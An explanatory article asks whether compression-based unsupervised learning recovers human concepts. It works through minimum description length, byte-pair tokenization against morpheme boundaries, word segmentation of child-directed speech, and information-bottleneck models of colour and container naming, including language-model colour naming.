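# Does unsupervised compression recover human concepts, and how can the match be tested?

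## What is being asked: compression, concepts and the match between them

Compression means describing data with fewer bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Unsupervised learning means learning from data without labels that say which category an item belongs to. A system that learns this way, by finding ways to store or predict its data using fewer bits, develops internal parts such as clusters of similar items, codewords, single neurons, or directions in its representations (the lists of numbers it uses to encode each input). We call any of these a "unit". People divide up the same data with concepts such as dog, tool or blue. The need for short descriptions may push any learner towards the categories people use, or many short descriptions may exist and people use just one of them.

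### Twelve things and eight properties

Suppose a table describes six animals (dolphin, seal, crab, horse, sheep, dog) and six tools (anchor, harpoon, trawl net, plough, pitchfork, spade) by eight yes-or-no properties. Five properties separate the animals from the tools: whether the thing eats, grows, breeds, can fall ill, or was made in a workshop. The other three separate sea from land: whether it belongs at sea, regularly gets wet with salt water, or is found on farms. Written out entry by entry, the table takes 12 × 8 = 96 bits.

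Suppose the things are sorted into animals and tools. One bit per thing records its group (12 bits), and one bit per property records whether a thing's group determines that property (8 bits). The group determines five properties, so each group needs only one entry for each of them (10 bits). The other three properties still need an entry for every thing (36 bits). The total is 66 bits. Sorting by sea and land also saves bits, but fewer, because it determines only three properties.

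| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Entry by entry | 96 |
| Sea and land | 86 |
| Animals and tools | 66 |
| Four groups (sea animals, land animals, sea tools, land tools) | 64 |
| Animals/tools and sea/land side by side | 48 |

Every row uses the same data. The shortest description keeps two groupings that cut across each other. If the rules allow only one grouping, the four-way split gives the shortest description, and if they allow only two groups, the split into animals and tools does.

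Real data can also support more than one grouping. In *A probabilistic model of cross-categorization*, Shafto, Kemp and colleagues (2011) ran a model that weighs the number of groups against the fit to data on 22 animals. It found a taxonomic grouping (mammals, birds and so on) and a roughly ecological one (land predators, aquatic predators, aerial predators, prey). When 25 undergraduates sorted the same animals in as many ways as they thought worthwhile, the model's predictions of which pairs would go together correlated with theirs at 0.71. A version restricted to a single grouping reached 0.48, but a rival model that first picked out a subset of similar features reached 0.70. The margins between descriptions can be small. On one artificial set of eight objects, the best pair of groupings beat a simpler single grouping by less than one bit and a more elaborate pair by about three, so a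 slightly different penalty for each extra group could have changed which description won.

In all such examples, somebody chose the properties. Rosch noticed this problem in *Principles of Categorization*, in experiments where people listed the attributes of objects. They listed "seat" for chair, which makes little sense to anyone who does not already know what a chair is, and "large" for piano, though pianos are large only compared with other furniture. A table of such attributes contains human concepts before any compression starts. A system that learns from pixels or raw text gets much less of this help.

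### Exact and approximate descriptions

Lossless compression lets the receiver rebuild the data exactly; lossy compression accepts some error in return for a shorter description. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain the lossless limit with marbles of four colours. If all four are equally likely, each draw costs 2 bits. If blue has probability ½, grey ¼, and yellow and green ⅛ each, the codewords 1, 01, 001 and 000 bring the average down to 1.75 bits, and no lossless code does better. That limit is the entropy:

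H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ [1 / p(x)]

The formula uses only probabilities, so it gives the same code length for marbles, letters or pixels if their probabilities are the same. Being short therefore does not show that a code's parts mean anything to people.

Measuring agreement between two ways of sorting takes a second quantity, mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one variable tells about another:

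I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Suppose the items are dolphin, horse, anchor and plough, each with probability ¼, and a learner puts the first three in cluster A and the plough alone in cluster B. The combination of A with "animal" has probability ½, A with "tool" ¼, and B with "tool" ¼. Cluster A has probability ¾ overall, B has ¼, and each human category has ½. The sum is

½ log₂(4/3) + ¼ log₂(2/3) + ¼ log₂ 2 ≈ 0.21 − 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.31 bits,

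out of the 1 bit it takes to settle whether something is an animal or a tool. Clusters that follow sea and land score exactly 0 here, even though sea and land is a real regularity that saves bits. Four clusters of one item each score the full bit, so a high score can also come from mere splitting.

Mutual information also gives the limit for lossy compression, which Claude Shannon worked out in 1959. The rate is the number of bits per item, and the distortion is the average error under some chosen measure. In the form that *Rethinking Lossy Compression* (2019) gives, the lowest achievable rate is

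R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all encodings whose expected distortion is at most D,

where X̂ is the reconstruction. The curve never rises as the tolerated error grows, and it is convex, as *Toward Goal-Oriented Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes. In practice that means diminishing returns: each further bit removes no more error than the bit before it.

Which grouping is most efficient depends on how errors are counted. Suppose a code for the twelve things in the earlier example can use only 28 bits, enough to put each thing in one of two groups and give each group a single answer on all eight properties. Grouping the things into animals and tools gets 18 of the 96 entries wrong, while grouping them into sea and land gets 30 wrong. But if only errors about the three sea-and-land properties count, the sea and land grouping makes none and the animal and tool grouping still makes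 18. The efficient grouping therefore depends on what the receiver needs to know. The information bottleneck makes this explicit by trading off the bits a code uses against the bits it keeps about something relevant.

### Learning and predicting as compression

The minimum description length principle, or MDL, turns all this into a rule for learning. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, introduces it with three sequences of 10,000 binary digits. A one-line program prints the first, which is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself will print it. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s, and this lopsidedness alone allows a code of roughly 72 per cent of the original length. Any regularity permits a shorter description, so the learner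 should pick the hypothesis H that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

the bits that describe the hypothesis plus the bits that describe the data D with its help. If the dog among the twelve things lived in a city and never saw a farm, 7 bits would be enough to point out the one wrong entry among 96. That is cheaper than giving the dog a group of its own, so the rule keeps the groups and notes the exception.

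The weak spot is L(H), the code length of the hypothesis, because hypotheses have no natural code. Data have a natural code length, −log₂ P(D|H), once a hypothesis assigns them probabilities. Grünwald concedes that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Switching between general-purpose programming languages changes the total by no more than a fixed constant, which matters little with enough data but can decide the result when data are scarce. So when someone reports that compression "found" a set of categories, it is fair to ask how short their description already was in the chosen code.

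Prediction comes in through arithmetic coding, which converts any predictor into a lossless compressor. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, illustrate it with the string AIXI. Start with the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among the possible first letters in proportion to their predicted probabilities. A has probability 0.45 and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.45. Divide that stretch among the possible second letters, and I, with probability 0.6, gets 0.09 to 0.36. Carry on to the end, then send a binary fraction that picks out the final interval. Well-predicted letters leave a wide interval, and a wide interval needs few digits. Apart from a small overhead, the message takes

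Σ −log₂ p(next symbol | previous symbols)

bits. Language models train to reduce this same sum, so a model with lower loss is a better compressor of its text.

The equivalence is exact, but it leaves out the size of the model. Delétang and colleagues found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size, against 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9 per cent, but counting the parameters at two bytes each raises that figure to 1,408.9 per cent. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail one way round this, the prequential code. The sender and receiver agree on the training procedure beforehand, and the sender encodes each block of data with the model trained on the earlier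 blocks. The receiver trains on the same blocks after decoding them and ends up with the same model, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the parameters.

Yang and colleagues also distinguish between weights that have a short description and representations that keep little information about the input, both of which researchers call compression. Neither is quite the same as low loss on the data. A language model can compress text very well while its representations keep a lot of information about the input, or can't be divided into units at all.

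### What psychologists mean by a concept

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts something as a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. A concept sorts things into members and non-members, though often without a sharp boundary. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students judged category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple–fruit, in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed with each other about bookends and frequently changed their own answers between sessions. No set of clusters can agree perfectly with all of those students, so any score for a match has to allow for that.

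People disagree about the edges of categories but agree strongly about typicality, meaning how good an example of its category an item is. They judge a robin to be a better example of a bird than a penguin, for instance. Rosch reports that people are faster to confirm that typical members belong to a category, and that children learn those members earlier; English speakers will say that a penguin is "technically a bird" but won't say this of a robin. Rosch and Mervis traced typicality to shared attributes. Typical members have many in common with the rest of their category and few with neighbouring categories.

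Researchers also disagree about what people store in order to make typicality judgements. *A simplicity principle in unsupervised human categorization* (Pothos and Chater, 2002) summarises two accounts. In prototype accounts, people compare a new item with a summary of the category's central tendency, while in exemplar accounts they compare it with remembered instances. Rosch insisted that typicality judgements do not settle which account is right. Likewise, a learned cluster with robins near the centre and penguins at the edge agrees with human judgements, but this is not evidence that the system stores birds the way people do.

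Categories also nest. Shown a poodle, most people will say "dog" rather than "animal" or "poodle", and psychologists call the level of "dog" the basic level. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) asked 200 students to list attributes for 90 object names at three levels. The students listed very few attributes common to furniture, many more for chair, and hardly any extra for kitchen chair. Among living things, tree and fish turned out to be basic, although the researchers had expected oak and trout to be. The level also shifts with knowledge. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) found that experts, within their own field, use the more specific names as often as the basic ones and categorise just as fast at that level. The result of comparing a model's units with human categories may therefore depend on which people supply the categories.

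There are decent reasons to expect compression and human concepts to match. Rosch's first principle was that categories should give the most information for the least mental effort, which is close to an informal statement of the rate–distortion trade-off. Pothos and Chater made the idea precise by predicting that people freely sorting unfamiliar items will prefer the groups that give the shortest encoding of the similarities between them, and four experiments supported the prediction. Fass and Feldman found that a concept's description length affects how easily people learn it.

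Pothos and Chater used abstract stimuli to keep general knowledge out, but everyday concepts draw heavily on it. They cite evidence that young children who learn that a person has some biological property, such as a spleen, will extend it to a worm more readily than to a toy monkey, although the monkey looks far more like a person. A code based on appearances would instead group the person with the toy monkey. A defender of compression can reply that the child is compressing a richer body of facts. That may well be right, but then we need to know which facts the child is using to predict how the child will group things.

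### Three claims about a unit

Statements that a model "has learned the concept of X" often run together three claims that need different evidence.

- **The unit is interpretable.** People can describe it well enough to predict when it will be active, whether or not they had the concept before. The natural test is to hand someone the description and have them predict the unit's activity on new inputs.
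- **The unit matches a human concept.** Its activity agrees, by some measure, with a category or property that people already have. The test compares the unit with items that people have labelled, and the choice of items matters. Freiesleben points out that if basketballs are the only orange things in the test images, a detector of orange will pass for a detector of basketballs.
- **The model uses the unit.** Removing or altering it changes the model's output in the way the concept would lead one to expect. Only an intervention can establish this, because a unit can track a concept closely while the output depends on other parts of the network.

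Freiesleben uses a hypothetical unit in an image classifier to illustrate how a unit can be interpretable without matching any concept people already had. Some fine surface textures are typical of sweaters, and a classifier can use them. A person who looked at enough patches could probably learn to predict when a unit for such a texture would respond. But people do not sort clothes by these textures, presumably because shape is easier to see from across a room.

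A catalogue of the units inside an AI model helps only if people can understand what the units stand for. One way to produce such a catalogue is with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that machine concepts differ from human ones and propose coining new words for the machine concepts that people would have to learn.

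## Compressing text: do words and word parts come out?

Text offers the simplest test of whether compression recovers human units, because the compressor can be a short program with a readable dictionary, and linguists have already marked the words and morphemes people use. Morphemes are the smallest parts of words that carry meaning, such as *walk* and *-ing* in *walking*. Researchers hide the boundaries between these units, compress the text, and compare the resulting dictionary with the units linguists marked.

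### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began in 1994 as a general compression method and is now the standard way to choose a language model's vocabulary, whose units are called tokens. It starts from single characters, adds the most frequent pair of neighbouring units to the vocabulary as a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The method is greedy, meaning it takes the step that looks best at the time and never undoes it.

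Take a corpus of twelve words: *walking* and *talking* three times each, *walked* and *playing* twice each, *talked* and *played* once each. That makes 80 letters. If ties go to the pair that comes first in the word, the first six merges are these:

| Merge | New unit | Occurrences | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | al | 9 | fragment |
| 2 | alk | 9 | fragment |
| 3 | in | 8 | fragment of *-ing* |
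| 4 | ing | 8 | suffix |
| 5 | alking | 6 | fragment of a stem plus a suffix |
| 6 | ed | 4 | suffix |

The corpus now takes 36 units, with words split as w|alking, w|alk|ed and p|l|a|y|ing. BPE has found both suffixes but none of the three stems. At the fifth merge, *alk* precedes *ing* six times and follows *w* only five times, so BPE joins *alking*, and *walk* can no longer form inside *walking*. *GreedTok Is a 0.3287-Approximation* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) describes the same problem with the string xaby. The units xa and by would cover it in two pieces, but if ab is common elsewhere, a greedy method takes ab first and blocks both. BPE also wastes a unit on *in*. It builds every unit from pairs, so it had to make *in* before *ing*, and then never uses it again. *Tokenisation via Convex Relaxations* (2026) lists these intermediate units among the reasons BPE loses compression.

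Three scores measure how well such splits match the linguists' boundaries. Boundary precision is the share of the boundaries placed that are real ones. Boundary recall is the share of the real boundaries found. The F-score combines them and is low if either is low:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The toy corpus has 12 real boundaries between a stem and its suffix. BPE places 24 boundaries inside words and finds 6 of the real ones, so its precision is 25 per cent, its recall 50 per cent and its F score 33 per cent. Cutting every word into single letters involves no learning, yet it gives perfect recall, a precision of 12 out of 68 and an F score of 30 per cent. That score is a null baseline, meaning the result of a method with no knowledge of the units, and BPE's is only slightly higher.

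A perfect search would need fewer units than BPE, but it would still find no morphemes in this corpus if the goal is the fewest units from a fixed number of entries. With the five morphemes *walk*, *talk*, *play*, *-ing* and *-ed* as entries, the corpus takes 24 units, far fewer than BPE needs with six new entries. But six entries are also enough to store all six words whole, and the corpus then takes 12 units.

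### Paying for the dictionary

When only the number of dictionary entries counts, a long entry adds no more to the total than a short one. The minimum description length principle also counts the bits needed to write out each entry. Brent and Cartwright (1996), in *Distributional regularity and phonotactic constraints are useful for segmentation*, used a two-part code of this kind. Each dictionary entry takes 3 bits plus a fixed number of bits per symbol, about 4.7 for an alphabet of 26 letters. Each unit in the text takes −log₂ of its share of all the units used. When the toy corpus is split into morphemes, the suffix *-ing* makes up 8 of the 24 units, so each use takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

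| Bits | Five morphemes | Six whole words |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon: 3 per entry | 15 | 18 |
| Lexicon: 4.7 per letter | 80 | 183 |
| Text | 54 | 30 |
| Total | 149 | 231 |

Whole words still give the shorter text, but their lexicon has to spell out *-ing* three times and each stem twice, so the lexicon and text together are much shorter with morphemes.

The same code can also join words that should stay separate. Brent and Cartwright show this with three utterances, written without spaces: "doyouseethekitty", "seethekitty" and "doyoulikethekitty". They count characters instead of bits, one for every letter in the lexicon, one for each entry's index number, and one for every word used in the text. The correct words total 39, with 26 for the lexicon and 13 for the text. Treating *thekitty* as one word lowers the total to 25 + 10 = 35. Adding *yousee* to the correct words raises the total from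 39 to 45, because *you* and *see* also occur apart and need entries of their own. But *do* and *you* never occur apart here, and joining them along with *thekitty* lowers the total to 32. Varied speech would eventually separate *the* from *kitty*, but it is less clear that it would separate pairs that people say together all the time.

### Finding words in unbroken speech

Brent and Cartwright tried the code on real speech, from nine mothers talking to children of about 18 months. They transcribed it sound by sound and removed the word boundaries, leaving only the breaks between utterances. Each transcript held about 527 words. They counted a word as found only if both of its ends were right, and compared the results with the correct number of boundaries placed at random. On average, 41.3 per cent of the words the program proposed were correct, and it found 47.3 per cent of the true words.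 The random boundaries scored 13.4 per cent on both measures. Adding two rules about English sounds raised the program's figures to 75.7 and 68.3 per cent. One required a vowel in every word, and the other allowed only legal consonant clusters at word edges. The rules also raised the score for random boundaries to 39.9 per cent, so a good part of the program's final score came from knowledge that compression had not supplied. However, a list of clusters collected from the edges of utterances worked just as well as one compiled by hand.

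Swapping in two other versions of the code hardly changed the scores, but changing the search method had a larger effect. A program that added only one boundary at a time did worse than one that could add two at once.

Goldsmith (2001), in *Unsupervised Learning of the Morphology of a Natural Language*, used description length to find stems and suffixes in European-language corpora of 5,000 to 500,000 words. Heuristics proposed changes to a grammar of word parts, and the program kept or rejected each change mostly according to the total description length. Goldsmith judged the result a good match to what a human morphologist would produce. The result also depends on the heuristics, because description length only ranks the analyses they propose.

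De Marcken handled joined words by letting lexicon entries consist of other entries. In *Linguistic Structure as Composition and Perturbation* (1996), *national football league* can be an entry that still contains its three words as separate units. On the million-word Brown corpus of English, stripped of spaces and punctuation, 90.5 per cent of the true words appeared at some level of the nested units, and units cut across only 1.7 per cent. With spaces and punctuation left in, the method compressed the corpus to 2.12 bits per character, compared with 2.95 for the common program gzip.

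These numbers are impressive, but the nested structure held about five times as many units as there were true words, and nothing in the code marks which level contains the words. Someone who already knows English has to pick out the words. De Marcken also points out that *scratching her nose* occurs five times in the corpus and has the same form as the idiom *kicking the bucket*. It is hard to see how a program given only the text could learn the idiom without also learning the coincidental phrase.

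*A Bayesian framework for word segmentation* (Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, 2009) gives the clearest evidence on where the errors come from. It applies two probabilistic models to 9,790 utterances of speech to young children. The models amount to two codes, since a more probable segmentation has a shorter code. The unigram model treats words as independent of each other, while the bigram model lets each word depend on the previous one. The search repeatedly revisited every possible word boundary, and starting from quite different segmentations made almost no difference to the result.

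| Model and corpus | Boundary precision | Boundary recall | Boundary F | Whole-word F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 92.4 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 53.8 |
| Unigram, words shuffled | 95.7 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 95.6 |
| Brent's 1999 program (also unigram) | 80.3 | 84.3 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Bigram | 90.3 | 80.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |

When the unigram model placed a word boundary it was nearly always right, but it missed more than a third of the real ones. Nearly 30 per cent of its units were joined words such as *what's that* and *do you*. The word *that* makes up 2.4 per cent of the corpus but 46 per cent of the words that follow *what's*. A model that assumes each word is independent of the last can only record this by treating the pair as a single word. Shuffling the words removes such dependencies, and the model then found almost all the boundaries. When the model was given the true word list and every other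 entry was heavily penalised, more than 20 per cent of its units were still joined words.

Brent's earlier program was built on the same assumption but scored better because its search missed shorter descriptions. Goldwater and colleagues found this by calculating how probable each segmentation was under Brent's own model. In code length, the program's output was 4 per cent longer than the correct segmentation, while the segmentation full of joined words was 9 per cent shorter. Better search alone would have made the program's match with human words worse.

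The bigram model did better because it could record that *what's* often precedes *that* without joining them into one word. Hu and Guo (2025), in *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation*, reimplemented both models and again found that the bigram model did better. It still joined some words, and it also split off the endings *-s*, *-ing* and *-ed* as separate words. These splits count as errors when the output is scored against words, though linguists would call the endings morphemes.

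### Language-model tokens and morphemes

Language models keep the spaces between words, so the open question is how they split the words themselves. Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, compared the vocabularies of five model families with morpheme boundaries. Average recall ran from 0.33 to 0.56 and precision from 0.11 to 0.23. Llama 2 had the highest recall but a precision of only 0.13, which the researchers attribute to its splitting words into very small pieces. The reference splits allow at most one prefix, one stem and one suffix per word, so a tokenizer that correctly separates two suffixes in a row loses precision. But *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) found that tokenizers miss boundaries between two suffixes much more often than those between stem and suffix, so a test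 that ignores boundaries between suffixes can also overstate a tokenizer's accuracy.

Tokenizers match morpheme boundaries better than chance, but not closely. In *Subword-Based Comparative Linguistics across 242 Languages Using Wikipedia Glottosets* (2026), BPE matched morpheme boundaries better than random splits in all 15 languages tested. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) used a stricter baseline, cutting after every character, on about 60,000 Hindi and 42,000 Marathi words. In the tokenizers built for Indian languages, 29 to 34 per cent of the boundaries inside words were real morpheme boundaries, about twice the baseline. No tokenizer reached an F-score above 0.48, and the best one split only 27 per cent of the Hindi words exactly as linguists did.

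Greedy merging can be very wasteful in the worst case, but it wastes little on ordinary text. *Greedy BPE with Replacement Counts Achieves the Tight Approximation Ratio* (2026) reports that it is guaranteed to achieve only (1 − e⁻²)/2, or about 43 per cent, of the best possible saving. For ordinary text, *Joint Optimization for Greedy Longest-match Tokenization* (2026) calculated a lower limit on the number of tokens that any vocabulary of the same size could achieve when a program reads from left to right and always takes the longest match. BPE came within 1 to 2 per cent of that limit, and a vocabulary optimised as a whole saved at most 0.78 per cent on new text.

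Two vocabularies with different tokens can give nearly equal token counts, so a better search might still remove many fragments like *alking*. But if the counts are that close, minimising them does little to favour morphemes over the alternatives. It does favour storing common words whole. That fits the finding in *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features* (2026) that smaller vocabularies, which have less room for whole words, usually match morphology better. The same study found that a method called Unigram, which selects pieces by how probable they make the text, generally matched morphology better than BPE, so changing what the method optimises does seem to matter.

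A tokenizer that matches morphemes poorly need not harm the language model. Arnett and colleagues compared their morpheme-match scores with model performance on seven language tasks. Recall explained 2.4 per cent of the variation in performance and precision explained 0.5 per cent, and better matches were associated with slightly worse performance.

### Do readers use the same pieces?

Linguists divide words into morphemes, but readers may rely on other units. Beinborn and Pinter (2023), in *Analyzing Cognitive Plausibility of Subword Tokenization*, found that people recognise a word faster when a tokenizer splits it into fewer tokens per letter. Word frequency may explain this, since common words get fewer tokens and people recognise them faster anyway.

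In the conference paper *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, Haslett, Chan and Hsiao (2025) used a sharper test based on priming, the speed-up in recognising one word after reading another. Their data covered 17 languages, with up to 1,000 target words in each. French readers took an average of 628 milliseconds to recognise *morphine* after *aspirine*, and 690 after the unrelated *conclusion*. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits both drug names before *-ine*. Across the languages, words that ended in the same token showed more priming than their number of shared letters would predict, and this held for all four tokenizers tested. At the beginnings of words, short overlaps aided recognition and longer ones interfered with it, as in earlier priming studies, but only when the overlap was a token. When English speakers in a free-association task answered a cue with a similar-sounding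 word, the two words tended to share a token, and other shared strings of letters did not improve the prediction.

This is good evidence that tokens capture letter strings that matter to readers, but weaker evidence that compression found the units readers use. The priming analysis controlled for the length of the shared string but not for how common it was or whether it was a morpheme, and BPE selects common strings by design. The tokens also made the models' judgements of meaning less like people's. Haslett and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of how related two words are with a measure based on the contexts in which the words occur. The correlation was 0.22 for pairs with no token in common and 0.05 for pairs that shared one, because GPT-4o tended to rate unrelated words as related if they shared a token.

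## Human categories as efficient codes: the information bottleneck and colour names

Compressing text recovers only some of the units people use. The reverse question is whether the categories people already use are good compressions. If they are, there is some reason to expect a system that compresses the same things well to end up with similar categories.

Most of the evidence concerns colour words, because researchers have unusually rich data on them. In the World Color Survey, speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips, and another team later collected English names for them. Some of the languages divide the chips among about three terms, while English speakers commonly use fourteen.

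### A speaker, a word and a listener

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, model naming as a game. A speaker sees a colour chip, the target U, and says one word, W. A listener then tries to work out which chip it was. Similar colours are easy to confuse, so the speaker's meaning M is a probability distribution over the chips, with the most probability on the chip the speaker saw and some on chips that look like it. The listener reconstructs the meaning by averaging all the meanings the speaker might express with that word, weighted by how likely each one is.

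The complexity of a naming system is I(M;W), the number of bits the words carry about the speaker's meanings. Its accuracy is I(W;U), the number of bits they give about the target. The information bottleneck objective combines the two, and an efficient system makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

The number β sets how many bits of complexity one bit of accuracy is worth.

Suppose four chips are equally common: light red, dark red, light blue and dark blue. Someone who sees one of them assigns a probability of 0.7 to that chip and 0.3 to the other shade of the same hue.

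| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| One word for everything | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 |
| "Light" and "dark" | 1 | 0.12 |
| A word for each chip | 2 | 1.12 |

Both two-word systems use each word half the time, so they have the same complexity. The system with "red" and "blue" is far more accurate because the speaker is sure of the hue and unsure of the shade. Among these four systems, a single word is best when β is below 1, "red" and "blue" are best from 1 to about 8.4, and four words are best above that. The second bit of complexity adds only 0.12 bits of accuracy, so it is worthwhile only if accuracy matters a great deal.

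Solving the problem for every value of β traces a curve of the highest possible accuracy at each level of complexity. The researchers measure how far a language falls below this curve by taking the difference between its score on the objective and the best possible score, dividing by β, and using the β that makes the result smallest. In the example, "light" and "dark" have an inefficiency of 0.88 bits, because "red" and "blue" achieve that much more accuracy at the same complexity. A second score measures how differently the language and the optimal system at that β group the chips, with 0 for identical groupings.

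### Colour names in 111 languages

Zaslavsky and colleagues placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between nearby colours roughly matches how different they look. They represented each meaning as a bell-shaped distribution around its chip. They used the naming data to estimate how often speakers need to mention each colour. To guard against overfitting, they made this estimate from four-fifths of the languages and scored the remaining fifth.

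On average, the held-out languages had an inefficiency of 0.18 bits and a dissimilarity of 0.18. Under an earlier model by Regier, Kemp and Kay, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, the figures were 0.70 and 0.47. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) later replicated the bottleneck model. All the survey languages lie at the simple end of the curve, with complexities between 0.84 and 2.65 bits. A separate word for every chip would take about 8.4 bits if all the chips were equally common.

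The model also accounts for details that counting colour terms misses. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) report in *Information-theoretic efficiency and semantic variation* that the optimal systems have soft boundaries and leave large regions of colour space without a consistent name, as real languages do. Small changes in β account for much of the variation between languages. New categories appear at particular values of β as it rises, in a sequence that captures key ideas from Berlin and Kay's 1969 theory of how languages gain colour terms.

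To judge whether 0.18 bits is impressive, we need to compare it with the scores other naming systems would get. One common control shifts every colour name the same number of columns around the hue circle and checks whether efficiency falls. Ranjan and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *When Efficient Communication Explains Convexity*, avoid this control because the columns are not evenly spaced in CIELAB, so shifting a category changes its shape as well as its position.

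Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) made a stricter comparison in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*. They picked between three and ten chips at random as category centres and named every other chip according to its distance from those centres. They kept 800 of these systems, all within the complexity range of the survey languages. The random systems tended to be more efficient than the human ones. About 38 per cent were unlike any language in the survey, and even these were more efficient than the human systems.

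Noise in the survey answers may explain part of the human deficit. But the result means that almost any set of compact regions in CIELAB makes a fairly efficient code, so being near the curve is weak evidence that a system's categories are human.

*The evolution of color naming reflects pressure for efficiency* (2022) compares the colour names of Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, at two points about forty years apart. The language had gained terms and made finer distinctions, and it was still close to the curve. Random drift that kept the categories structured, but without any pressure for efficiency, would have been unlikely to produce this outcome. This is better evidence than data from a single point in time, though it comes from one language.

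### Containers and animals

In *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019) applied the same model to names for household containers. Thirty-two Dutch speakers and thirty French speakers had named 192 pictures of containers such as bottles, boxes and tubes. No standard perceptual space exists for containers, so they estimated similarities from how 65 Dutch speakers had sorted the pictures into piles. For comparison, they made 10,000 altered versions of each language by randomly reassigning the containers among the existing naming patterns.

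| Naming system | Inefficiency (bits) | Dissimilarity to optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Dutch, containers reassigned | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| French | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| French, containers reassigned | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Each language was more efficient than all 10,000 of its altered versions, and bilingual speakers' names were about as efficient as monolinguals'. The optimal systems for both languages included a category much like *tube*. The system fitted to Dutch also separated *bouteille* from *flacon*, a distinction that French speakers make but Dutch speakers don't.

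However, the altered versions are a fairly easy null baseline to beat. Random reassignment means that similar containers no longer tend to share a name, so any sensible vocabulary would do better. The similarities also came from people sorting objects into piles, which is already a form of categorisation. The result is therefore good evidence that container names fit the groups people form when sorting, but weaker evidence that compression alone would produce those groups.

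For animals, the researchers compared the optimal systems with a sequence that Brown proposed in 1984 from data on 144 languages. In that sequence, languages gain general terms for fish, birds and snakes before terms for mammals and for worms and small insects. The optimal systems capture some aspects of this order as they grow from two categories to four. The comparison is rough because critics had faulted Brown's data as inaccurate. The researchers also built the meanings from the kinds of features people list for animals, so the problem Rosch noticed with attribute lists applies here.

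### Colour names from language models

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, tested whether language models produce efficient colour categories even though they aren't trained on the information bottleneck objective. For each of the 330 chips, they gave 39 models from six families the chip's red, green and blue values and had the models choose among fourteen English colour words.

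No model matched English speakers perfectly, but Google's Gemini 2.0 and Gemma 3 27B came close. Many models produced simpler systems than English, and some smaller ones produced no coherent categories at all. Larger models and those with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and suitable responses, generally did better. But neither size nor instruction tuning guaranteed an efficient system or a close match with English, as shown by Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters and is instruction-tuned. Two models produced categories that resembled those of little-documented languages in the survey more than those of English.

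Imel and Zaslavsky also followed one model, Olmo 2 32B, through its training. The match between its colour naming and that of English speakers rose only slightly during a first stage of up to 6 trillion tokens, then jumped within the first 1,000 steps of a second stage on selected text that included instructions. So getting better at predicting text in general did little to bring the model's colour names closer to English. The model may still have learned the categories in the first stage without learning to answer direct questions about them, which this test cannot rule out.

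### Passing invented words down the generations

A model that names colours like an English speaker may simply have learned English usage from its training data. To look for a more general tendency, Imel and Zaslavsky used iterated learning, in which each learner sees a sample of the previous learner's answers and has to guess the rest. Over many rounds, the learners' own biases gradually reshape the naming system.

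Griffiths and Kalish worked out the ideal case in 2007. In their model, all learners start with the same prior beliefs about which languages are likely, and each adopts a language with a probability that reflects both those beliefs and the examples. In a long enough chain, each language appears with a frequency equal to its prior probability. If compact categories have a prior probability of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent of the late generations will have them, whatever system the chain started with.

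Xu, Dowman and Griffiths ran the experiment with people in 2013, using twenty chains of thirteen generations. Each chain began with a random assignment of two to six made-up words to the colour chips. Each person learned the words for some of the chips and then named all 330, and the next person learned from those answers. The systems became more regular and came to resemble those in the World Color Survey. Imel and colleagues later analysed the systems and found that they had also moved close to the curve of optimal systems.

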